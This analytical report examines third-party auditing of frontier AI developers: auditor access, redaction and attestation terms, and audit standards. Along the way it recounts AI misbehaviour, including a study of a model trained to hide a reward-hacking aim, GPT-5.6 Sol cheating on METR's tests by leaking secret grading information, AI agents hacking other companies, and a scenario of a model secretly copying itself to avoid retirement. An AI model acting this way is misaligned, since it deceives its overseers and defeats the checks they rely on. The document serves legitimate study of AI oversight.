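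OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to its stronger safeguards and the detailed reports it had published (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The first point has some force, since Anthropic has disclosed hacking by its own agents, but it is a better argument for investigating more companies than for dropping this case. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the allegations.

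At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms children and gives adults dangerous advice. The Canadian province of British Columbia has sued over a mass school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT (Anews' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026)). An audit of catastrophic risks would probably leave out everyday harms like these.

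In the same week as California's suit, OpenAI announced agreements giving four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to its internal systems (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The suit was probably not the main cause, because such agreements take time to negotiate and OpenAI cited its commitments under the accord. Still, a company under investigation has an extra reason to give auditors access.

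Lawsuits usually come after the damage, can take years, and depend on somebody establishing what happened. After the Hugging Face attack, two private non-profit evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, did much of that work and produced a 91-page report.

### Whether governments can keep up

Governments may lack the people and equipment to supervise AI developers. Brundage and colleagues don't want the public to rely on governments alone, because they doubt their expertise, capacity and agility. Hatheway reports that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power, and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, fears a "tokenocracy", in which only people with access to enough computing power can do the research needed to hold developers accountable (Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming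 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026)).

A slow regulator can also make a legal duty meaningless. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If the agency were understaffed and fell behind, models could be released before their evaluations were finished.

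But the institute also suggests that a government-run assessment might be faster than a private one, because there are only about five frontier developers and a market of private assessors would have to start from scratch. The UK AI Security Institute shows that a government can hire capable testers. Private auditors also lack agreed methods for testing complicated systems. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, described tests involving several interacting AI systems as "a mess" (NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026)).

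Most current proposals combine private testing with some public power. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which the government sets the outcomes AI systems must achieve, and licensed private organisations verify whether they do. Third Way, an American think tank, wants mandatory checks by CAISI or licensed private verifiers before release. The table compares these with Connecticut's pilot and the federal FRONTIER Act bill.

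| Arrangement | Who checks the developer | Must the developer take part? | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fathom's model | Licensed private verifiers | No | Set standards and withdraw a verifier's licence |
| Connecticut's pilot | Up to five approved private verifiers | No | Approve the verifiers |
| Third Way's proposal | CAISI or licensed private verifiers | Yes | Require a review before release |
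| FRONTIER Act bill | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | Yes | License verifiers and impose emergency restrictions |

A voluntary scheme doesn't answer the argument for public authority, because a developer that expects to fail can stay out. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to answering it. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, the act would require developers to retain a licensed verifier if they had revenue above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years. That threshold spares start-ups the most expensive requirement, which partly meets the worry that regulation would protect incumbents. The article raises the concern that too few verifiers would qualify, so companies would wait months for an assessment. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic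 member of Congress, considers third-party audits insufficient and wants mandatory government review instead.

Licensing has failed before. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, recalls that the credit-rating agencies were government-certified when they gave bundles of risky loans their safest rating before the 2008 financial crash. The threat of losing a licence is also weak when regulators are reluctant to close a large firm. The industry's other main suggestion is a self-regulatory body like the one American brokers have. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, would give such bodies a narrow role but not let them replace public oversight.

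A mixed arrangement probably works only if the findings reach someone who can act on them. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, on New York's frontier AI law, argues that confidentiality agreements must not keep an assessor's findings from regulators. Regulators also need enough staff to understand those findings and spot a weak audit. The *Position Statement* from interface, a European think tank, recommends funding a market of outside assessors while building governments' own capacity to evaluate models. A regulator with that capacity could repeat some of the auditors' work, much as New York's comptroller did when he rechecked the 32 companies.

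## How much an auditor must see, and may publish

Neither private auditors nor government inspectors can judge evidence they haven't seen. In the autumn of 2026, outside assessors started work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI agreed to let some in. Much of the argument since then has been about what the companies let assessors see and what they let them publish. These are separate questions, because an auditor might see nearly everything and still be able to publish only a verdict, which readers then have to take on trust.

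### What each kind of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that an auditor who can only query a model, which is called black-box access, will miss too much. The paper compares this with two wider kinds of access. White-box access covers the model's weights, its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a particular input) and its gradients (which show how a small change in one number would change the output). Outside-the-box access covers the developer's training data, code, documents and test results, and in practice the staff who can explain them.

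| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | That the model misbehaves on some of the inputs the auditor tried | What it does on other inputs, and why |
| White-box | Abilities and weaknesses that queries alone would probably miss, and some of their causes | How the company trained the model, and whether customers get the same one |
| Outside-the-box | How the company built and tested the model, and whether it followed its own rules | Whether the records are complete, and what the model does in situations nobody tested |

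People use these labels differently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, includes training data and documentation in white-box access. It also uses "grey-box" for a partial view of the internals, such as the scores a model gives to each possible next word. A company that promises "white-box access" could therefore mean access to the weights alone or to nearly everything it has on the model.

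Gradients are most useful for finding rare faults. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains one particular string of five tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 3 × 10²³ possible strings, and an auditor who tries them at random has almost no chance of finding the right one. Gradients show which changes to a string would make the bad output more likely, so the auditor can improve the string step by step. The advantage over black-box testing is smaller than this example suggests, because black-box testers don't search at random and gradient searches sometimes fail.

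An auditor who has the weights can also train the model a little further. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still be capable of explaining it, and a short round of training to remove the refusals will often show whether it is. This matters if thieves might steal the weights, because they could do the same training.

An auditor cannot answer some questions by examining only the model. For example, a model that scores 90 percent on a safety test may have seen the test questions in training, and the simplest way to check is to search the training data. The developer may also have run the test five times and reported only the best result, which its records might show.

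Casper and colleagues also want auditors to state what access they had, so that readers can judge how much a clean report is worth.

### A model with a planted secret

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) is the closest thing to an experiment on auditors' access. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, gave a language model a secret aim and asked other researchers to find it.

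Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second program that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They trained the language model on made-up documents that described these flaws as established fact, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which it had only read about. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of scoring well with reward models, rather than 47 separate habits. Finally, they trained the model to conceal this aim when asked about it.

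Four teams that did not know the aim then had three days to look for it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found it. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not.

The successful teams tried to provoke the model into revealing what it was hiding. They also searched the training data, where anyone using the right search terms could find the made-up documents. Finally, they used sparse autoencoders, a technique that breaks a model's internal activity into pieces that people can label, and some of those pieces pointed towards reward models.

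This is decent evidence that wider access helps, but four teams is very few. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The teams also had different members. And because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, we can't tell from the result which mattered more.

The data may have helped more here than it would in practice. A developer that accidentally gives a model a bad aim won't have written documents describing it, so an auditor may have nothing so obvious to search for. But the researchers later found a simple method that doesn't require access to the weights. When they had the model write the user's side of a conversation instead of its own, its output revealed information about the flaws. Ordinary chat products don't usually allow this, but a slightly more flexible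 interface might have been enough for the fourth team, if someone on it had thought of the method.

### Three engagements in 2026

Outsiders examined, or agreed to examine, real developers under three quite different sets of terms during 2026.

| | METR's Frontier Risk Report | METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | The most capable internal models of four companies | Data on released and unreleased models | Selected released and unreleased models |
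| Documents | Non-public information on abilities, internal use and monitoring | Private risk report; data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use | Different for each assessor |
| Interviews | Not listed among the things companies provided | About 15 | Apollo can talk to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Duration | Four weeks | Eleven weeks | Six weeks (Transluce) to four months (Apollo) |
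| Publication | No company veto, but companies could redact or withdraw | METR's main conclusions free; Anthropic could redact anything non-public | Own reports, subject to redaction and other limits |

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use its best internal model and read the model's unedited written reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on all four. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, which METR considers an improvement on some of its earlier agreements. METR concluded overall that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

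METR acknowledges that this pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could have dropped out silently before it approved the release of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company started and then left. METR mentioned redactions only where it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions, and a number of interesting details were removed without a note. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the public report doesn't help readers much in judging which of the four was the most careful.

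METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went much deeper, at a single company. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a speedup that could make dangerous abilities arrive suddenly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly 28 person-weeks. The project was separate from the work of the six-person team that METR has embedded at Anthropic.

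METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Inside data affected this estimate. Anthropic had finished training three models between July and October that the public had never used, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace. Adding the unreleased models makes that argument hard to sustain and raises the estimate from about 1.7 times the old rate to about 1.9. The increase is small compared with the uncertainty, since METR's 95 percent interval runs from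 1.5 to 2.8, but no outsider could have collected the evidence behind it.

METR also read two versions of the same document. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that a figure above 2 was plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, although it disagreed with the company over a warning threshold. METR also found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,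 research group says*. Nobody could have made that criticism from the public version alone, because its statement was arguably true.

The third engagement is really four. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, gives each assessor a different job:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months on whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it has happened inside the company, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning could detect it.
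- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It can sample saved copies of the model, records of what the model did, and the alerts from OpenAI's monitoring. A second METR project, on the monitoring itself, depends on the two sides agreeing its scope.
- Transluce will check whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are any good.
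- Goodfire will study the internals of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

Goodfire's work is close to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplying expertise, and it probably adds the least accountability of the four. Apollo's work is the most substantial. If all six people work full time, it comes to about 100 person-weeks, over three times what METR spent on acceleration at Anthropic.

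Auditors also need enough time to read what they are allowed to see. Two METR researchers and one from another non-profit had six days on site in total to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They were allowed to read far more material than they could read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

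### What redaction takes away

A redaction right lets a developer remove non-public information from an auditor's published report. Developers that share secrets with an auditor will nearly always want this right. But they can also use it to remove anything that embarrasses them, and readers cannot see what was removed.

In an October 2026 statement of its approach to risk assessment, METR insists on being able to disclose whether the company it is assessing used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended significantly on what the company removed. It did so in November, telling readers that it had been free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Its report also has a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing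 what they covered.

Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Co-founder Sam McCandlish explained further in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

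This seems a good reason for some redactions, since instructions for speeding up progress would be out of place in a report on the dangers of rapid progress. But there are safety and commercial reasons to remove the same material, so an outsider can't tell how much each contributed. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

Anthropic also did not use its right to redact to hide METR's conclusions. METR was able to publish that progress had roughly doubled and that Anthropic's own report had understated it. But the redactions removed evidence the public would need to dispute those conclusions. For example, METR wrote that it had seen no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from continuing, but thezvi notes that the analysis of those bottlenecks was redacted. A reader who expects a shortage of chips to slow Anthropic down therefore cannot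 check whether METR weighed that properly. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR would like on a question this important.

A report can omit much of its evidence without redacting any text. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found no specific redactions that needed comment. But the report relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and gave readers only summaries of the results. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the rest out.

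### Attestation

OpenAI's pilot also bars Apollo from publishing information from its discussions with OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it (the agreement calls this attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that somebody turned off a monitoring system for a weekend. Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If the logs are outside Apollo's scope and OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal but presumably not the story.

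There is a fair case for this rule, because engineers can be wrong or exaggerate, and a company shouldn't have to answer for gossip in a published audit. A careful auditor would look for a second source anyway. But under the rule, the company learns in advance which remarks interest the auditor, and it may be able to guess who made them. Employees who realize this may say less. The rule's value therefore depends on how often Apollo can check things for itself, which is another reason its access to logs and training records matters so much.

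Apollo's redaction terms with OpenAI are in one respect better than METR's with Anthropic. thezvi quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". By METR's description, Anthropic's right to redactions covered any non-public information. How well Apollo's limit works will depend on who decides, in a dispute, why OpenAI wanted something removed.

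### How far "employee-like access" goes

OpenAI's chief executive promised in September to match Anthropic's "employee-like access", but the November pilot gave Transluce less than that. Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one that has never been released. They can also read selected alignment tests, safety case documents and a large number of records from past training and testing. OpenAI approves each team member in advance and can reject people over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during that time, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce also cannot publish any results about internal-only models. If it found that only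 an unreleased model deceived its testers, it could not publish that finding.

Apollo's team can hold substantive conversations only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI first. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the staff messaging service (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what outsiders have overlooked.

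Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, says the company can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. It contrasts the pilot with a proposal for alignment assessments that METR published in October. METR wanted outside experts to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as staff doing similar research, including the programs that train the models and run simulations. According to thezvi, METR also wanted to analyse internal incidents, citing the Hugging Face attack as an example. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope it has given METR is narrower than the proposal.

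Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who has since left OpenAI, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after the September promise. "Why are we having these conversations at all?" he asked his colleagues, and he says nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI told NPR in reply that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list, and that they get some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, described this as deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking "key, relevant and timely safety claims".

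Much of this is reasonable for a first attempt. An assessor checking whether OpenAI's alignment tests work should look at the tests and their results, and doesn't obviously need access to Slack. The choice of questions is a more serious problem. As thezvi points out, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the main job Amodei had in mind for embedded evaluators. The pilot could therefore meet its own goals without showing whether OpenAI follows them. To find out whether managers skip a safety review when a release date is close, an assessor would want to see ordinary messages and unscheduled conversations, which are missing here.

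### Letting outsiders see more without leaks

Deep access does put developers at risk. An outsider could leak research secrets or a model's weights, or have a laptop stolen. In a project that Google supported, Hurel and colleagues mapped these risks with 39 experts from AI companies, evaluation groups, government and elsewhere. They list seven, including theft of the model, accidental exposure of confidential material, and "access persistence", where an evaluator's login still works after the job has ended.

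They then rated the severity of each risk for six types of access, from simple queries to model internals, training data and computing infrastructure. The ratings are the experts' judgements, since there is little public record of leaks through evaluators. Still, a matrix like this is useful in a negotiation, because a company that refuses access to its training data "for security reasons" has to say which risk it means, and the auditor can then offer a precaution against it.

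Some precautions are physical. OpenAI's protocols provide for a secure on-site environment, where Transluce's staff will work on OpenAI's devices. Assessors can safely see more if they never take anything out of the building, but a company that owns the computers may be able to watch what they search for.

Casper and colleagues suggest that developers let auditors run white-box methods through a software interface. The auditor submits an analysis, the developer's machines run it on the model's weights, and the auditor receives only the results. This suits planned analyses better than open-ended exploration, and the auditor has to trust that the machines ran the analysis on the right model.

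Evaluators can also make it safer for companies to work with them. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, including which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename.

Hurel and colleagues base their recommended controls on established security principles, including need-to-know and least privilege, which give people only the access their task requires. These principles don't fit auditors well because an auditor, unlike a contractor who comes to fix a particular database, often can't say in advance which record will matter. If a company releases only what the auditor can already justify, it in effect decides what the audit will find. Limits on time and copying seem less harmful, because they restrict what an auditor can take away but not where the auditor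 can look.

Publication can also be partial. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and a redacted version to the public. Disputes over access or redactions can go to the same committee. This is better than a report that only the company's managers see in full, though the committee is part of the organisation being examined. A regulator could also receive the full version.

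Some redactions could also expire. Secrets about training methods lose much of their value once competitors work them out, which may take only a year or two in this industry. An agreement could require the company to release redacted evidence after a fixed time unless it can show that the evidence is still dangerous. The release would come too late to inform a decision about the current model, but the company and the auditor would have more reason to describe the evidence fairly now if they both knew that outsiders would eventually read it.

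### What would show how much is enough

No one yet knows how much each additional kind of access raises the chance of finding a fault. The hidden-objective game could be extended to measure this. Researchers would plant faults in several models, include some with no planted fault, and randomly assign teams to have queries only, queries and weights, queries and training data, or all three, with equal time. They would count false alarms as well as successes. The experiment wouldn't need many teams if the effect is large. With three teams on queries alone and three with full access, a result in which all the full-access teams succeeded and all the others failed would happen by chance only one time in 20.

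A game like this tests access to models, but access to companies is harder to study. One option is to plant faults in the records. For instance, a company's board could secretly stage a few breaches of its release procedure and see whether the auditors notice. Companies may not like this, but many already pay for penetration tests.

Redactions do harm if they remove evidence that would have changed readers' conclusions. To test this, one group of experts could read the full version of a report like METR's, under the same confidentiality terms, while another read only the public version. If both groups came to similar estimates of how fast Anthropic was accelerating, the redactions did little harm.

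Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for in OpenAI's pilot, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. The two intend to examine the same alignment tests again in early 2027, with broader access and over about eight weeks. If the second study finds serious faults that were already there during the pilot, the pilot's six weeks with a handful of models were too little.

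## What an auditor measures against

Even an auditor who can read every record needs criteria for what counts as a pass. Suppose the records show that a developer ran nine of its ten planned safety tests before a release. That would break a promise to run all ten, but not a promise to run the ones the developer judged relevant.

The auditor also has to fix the criteria before looking at the evidence. Suppose there are five reasonable criteria for a safety audit, and a careful developer has a 90 percent chance of meeting each one, while a careless developer has a 30 percent chance. If the auditor commits to one criterion in advance, the careful developer is three times as likely to pass as the careless one. If the company can instead choose a criterion after seeing which ones it met, the careless developer passes with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent, assuming the five are independent.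 The careful developer passes almost always, so a pass is then almost no help in telling the two apart.

Criteria can come from:

- the company's own claims, such as a published promise not to release a model above a certain level of risk;
- a published standard that applies to every company;
- the law.

An auditor can check a company against its own claims quite precisely, but a company that promises very little can easily pass. A common standard makes companies comparable but takes years to write. Laws carry penalties, but legislators tend to use general words and leave the details to others. The three can overlap, as in Illinois, where the law makes a developer's own safety framework part of what the auditor checks.

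### Vague duties and the first platform audits

The European Union has already required audits before anyone had agreed how to measure compliance. Under its Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The first reports came out in late 2024.

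Some duties in the act are definite, such as keeping a searchable public archive of advertisements, but others are vague. Platforms must handle reports of illegal content in a "timely" manner and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, such as harm to elections. The act sets no specific deadline for the first duty and no measure of success for the second. The European Commission's audit rules require each platform to give its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and several of the first audit reports relied on the platforms' definitions of the vague terms.

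Suppose one platform aims to deal with reports within 24 hours and succeeds 90 percent of the time, while another aims for seven days and succeeds 99 percent of the time. An auditor who expects platforms to hit their own targets 95 percent of the time will fail the first and pass the second, even though the first is probably much faster.

The Commission could fix this case by publishing a number. It would struggle to do the same for elections, because nobody knows how much a set of measures must reduce the risk to count as effective. An auditor can confirm only that the platform wrote a risk assessment and adopted some measures, which is close to what Power calls the control of control. Accountants have an easier task because detailed rules specify when a company may record a sale.

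### What the AI standards cover

Krywko reported in September 2026 that no standard existed for a rigorous AI audit (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Standards do exist for related areas.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its systems, and keep reviewing how well these measures work. A certification firm can check that it does all this. The standard contains no test of what a model can do and no maximum level of risk. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025 and has since disclosed that its agents hacked into other companies' systems. Certification doesn't rule this out, because a company can have an orderly process for managing risks and still misjudge one.

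A companion standard from July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to the certification firms and covers matters such as their auditors' competence. Competence can be a demanding requirement. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role.

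The technical standards behind the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems are called harmonised standards. Once the Commission formally lists one, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the duties that standard covers. The European standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment that October.

The most powerful general-purpose models come under the Code of Practice instead. Under the Code, each developer should define measurable tiers of risk, state which tiers it considers acceptable, and evaluate its models rigorously. An auditor can therefore check a developer against definite limits, but the developer sets those limits itself, so two companies could both comply while accepting quite different risks.

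### When answers stand in for actions

A standard could avoid this vagueness by naming a test and a passing score. It would then depend on the test's construct validity, the degree to which the test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists have the same problem with personality questionnaires. A questionnaire about extraversion, for example, is valid only if the people who score high on it behave in an extraverted way.

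*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that a popular kind of AI safety test fails this requirement. In these tests, the tester describes a situation in a few sentences and asks a language model what it would do or which action is right, often with a short list of answers. One item casts the model as a babysitter choosing between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained.

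To judge an AI agent's safety from such answers, the tester has to assume that the model will behave the same way once a developer has connected it to tools, memory and other software (the scaffold), and that its behaviour in some situations is a good guide to its behaviour in others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on the scaffold, and illustrate the problem with the example of a model that is about to be replaced.

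In the questionnaire version, the tester tells the model that the company will retire it tomorrow, that it has access to the company's files, and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it will. In the realistic version, an agent receives a jumble of office material, including staff messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about updating to a new version of the model, and a file explaining how to carry out updates. Nobody mentions retirement or copying. The agent would have to work out for itself that the email concerned it and that it could do something about the update.

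The agent also has more options than "yes" and "no". It can run commands, search the web or write to people, and each action changes what it sees next. A model may sincerely pick the right answer on a questionnaire, yet that answer may have little to do with what happens forty steps into a task. The model may also recognise that it is taking a test. The questionnaire works only if the model can predict its own behaviour and reports the prediction honestly.

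This is a strong argument against taking the inference for granted, but it doesn't show that the inference is false. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question open. Questionnaires can still show whether a model can predict what people consider ethical, and a model that chooses to endanger the child deserves a closer look. But an auditor shouldn't accept a standard that counts a model as safe because it scores, say, 95 percent on a questionnaire. To justify that standard, somebody would have to give a few dozen models both the questions and the matching agent tasks, and find that the models with better answers also behaved better.

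### GPT-5.6 Sol and the price of cheating

METR's time horizon avoids the gap between words and actions, because the model has to do the work. METR hired programmers and timed them on the same tasks. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, for instance, took them about eight hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR then gives a model over 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains. It fits a curve to the results, roughly

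chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a person and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining number, h, is the 50 percent time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

This worked well enough until models began to cheat a lot. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

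METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR scored the cheating attempts | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its normal rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows how much the rule for counting cheats matters. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, with three honest successes, three cheats and four failures. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheats count as failures, 43 percent (three out of seven) if METR leaves them out, and 60 percent if they count as successes. The model's horizon is below 16 hours at the first two rates and above 16 hours at the third. Such a shift moves the curve most when it affects the longest tasks, where data are scarcest.

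None of the three rules for scoring cheating is obviously right. Scoring a cheat as a failure can underestimate the model, which might have been able to do the task honestly. Scoring it as a success treats the ability to steal the answer as the ability to produce it. Excluding cheats left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

If a safety policy required extra safeguards once a model's horizon reached 40 hours, a developer who had already seen the results could choose the first rule and avoid the safeguards. METR prevented such a choice by fixing its rule beforehand, but it did not consider any of the three numbers robust, so it still lacked a valid measurement. It relied instead on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend. From these it judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art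 and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. That judgement seems sensible, but it is considerably less precise than a numerical measurement.

The measure was noisy even without the cheating. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 overlap substantially, although the models came out 15 months apart and the later one was obviously more capable. A trend over several years can still be detected despite that much noise, but one model's score is too imprecise to base a rule on.

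### Longer and messier tasks

In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that were more open-ended. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

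Both changes make measurement harder. Timing people on a task that takes weeks is expensive, so a tester gets few timings or has to estimate them. No program can check whether a new evaluation is useful, so someone has to read it and decide, and another reader may disagree.

The results are also uneven because of how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Benchmarks tend to use the same kind of task for the same reason, so their results are likely to look best where training has helped most.

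OpenAI's own records, reported in *Research acceleration* (2026), suggest how large the gap may be. In October, the company's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. Completion rates by type of work ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the software that serves models to users. A reader who knew only that METR's horizons had passed ten hours would have expected much higher rates.

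Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that the benchmark charts badly mislead people about both current abilities and future growth. He is persuasive about current abilities, since benchmark makers tend to choose clearly defined tasks. But OpenAI's and METR's task times aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI estimated how long its tasks would take its own staff, who know the code, whereas a programmer whom METR hires may need hours to learn it. His case about growth looks weaker, because OpenAI's success rates had been 23 and 13 percent in March and at least doubled in seven months. An auditor can more safely conclude that a time horizon measures performance on tidy software tasks, and that a standard should not use it as a measure of research ability in general.

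### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

That difficulty applied when METR reviewed what Anthropic had written about automated research in its August risk report. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the threshold Anthropic has set itself as the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

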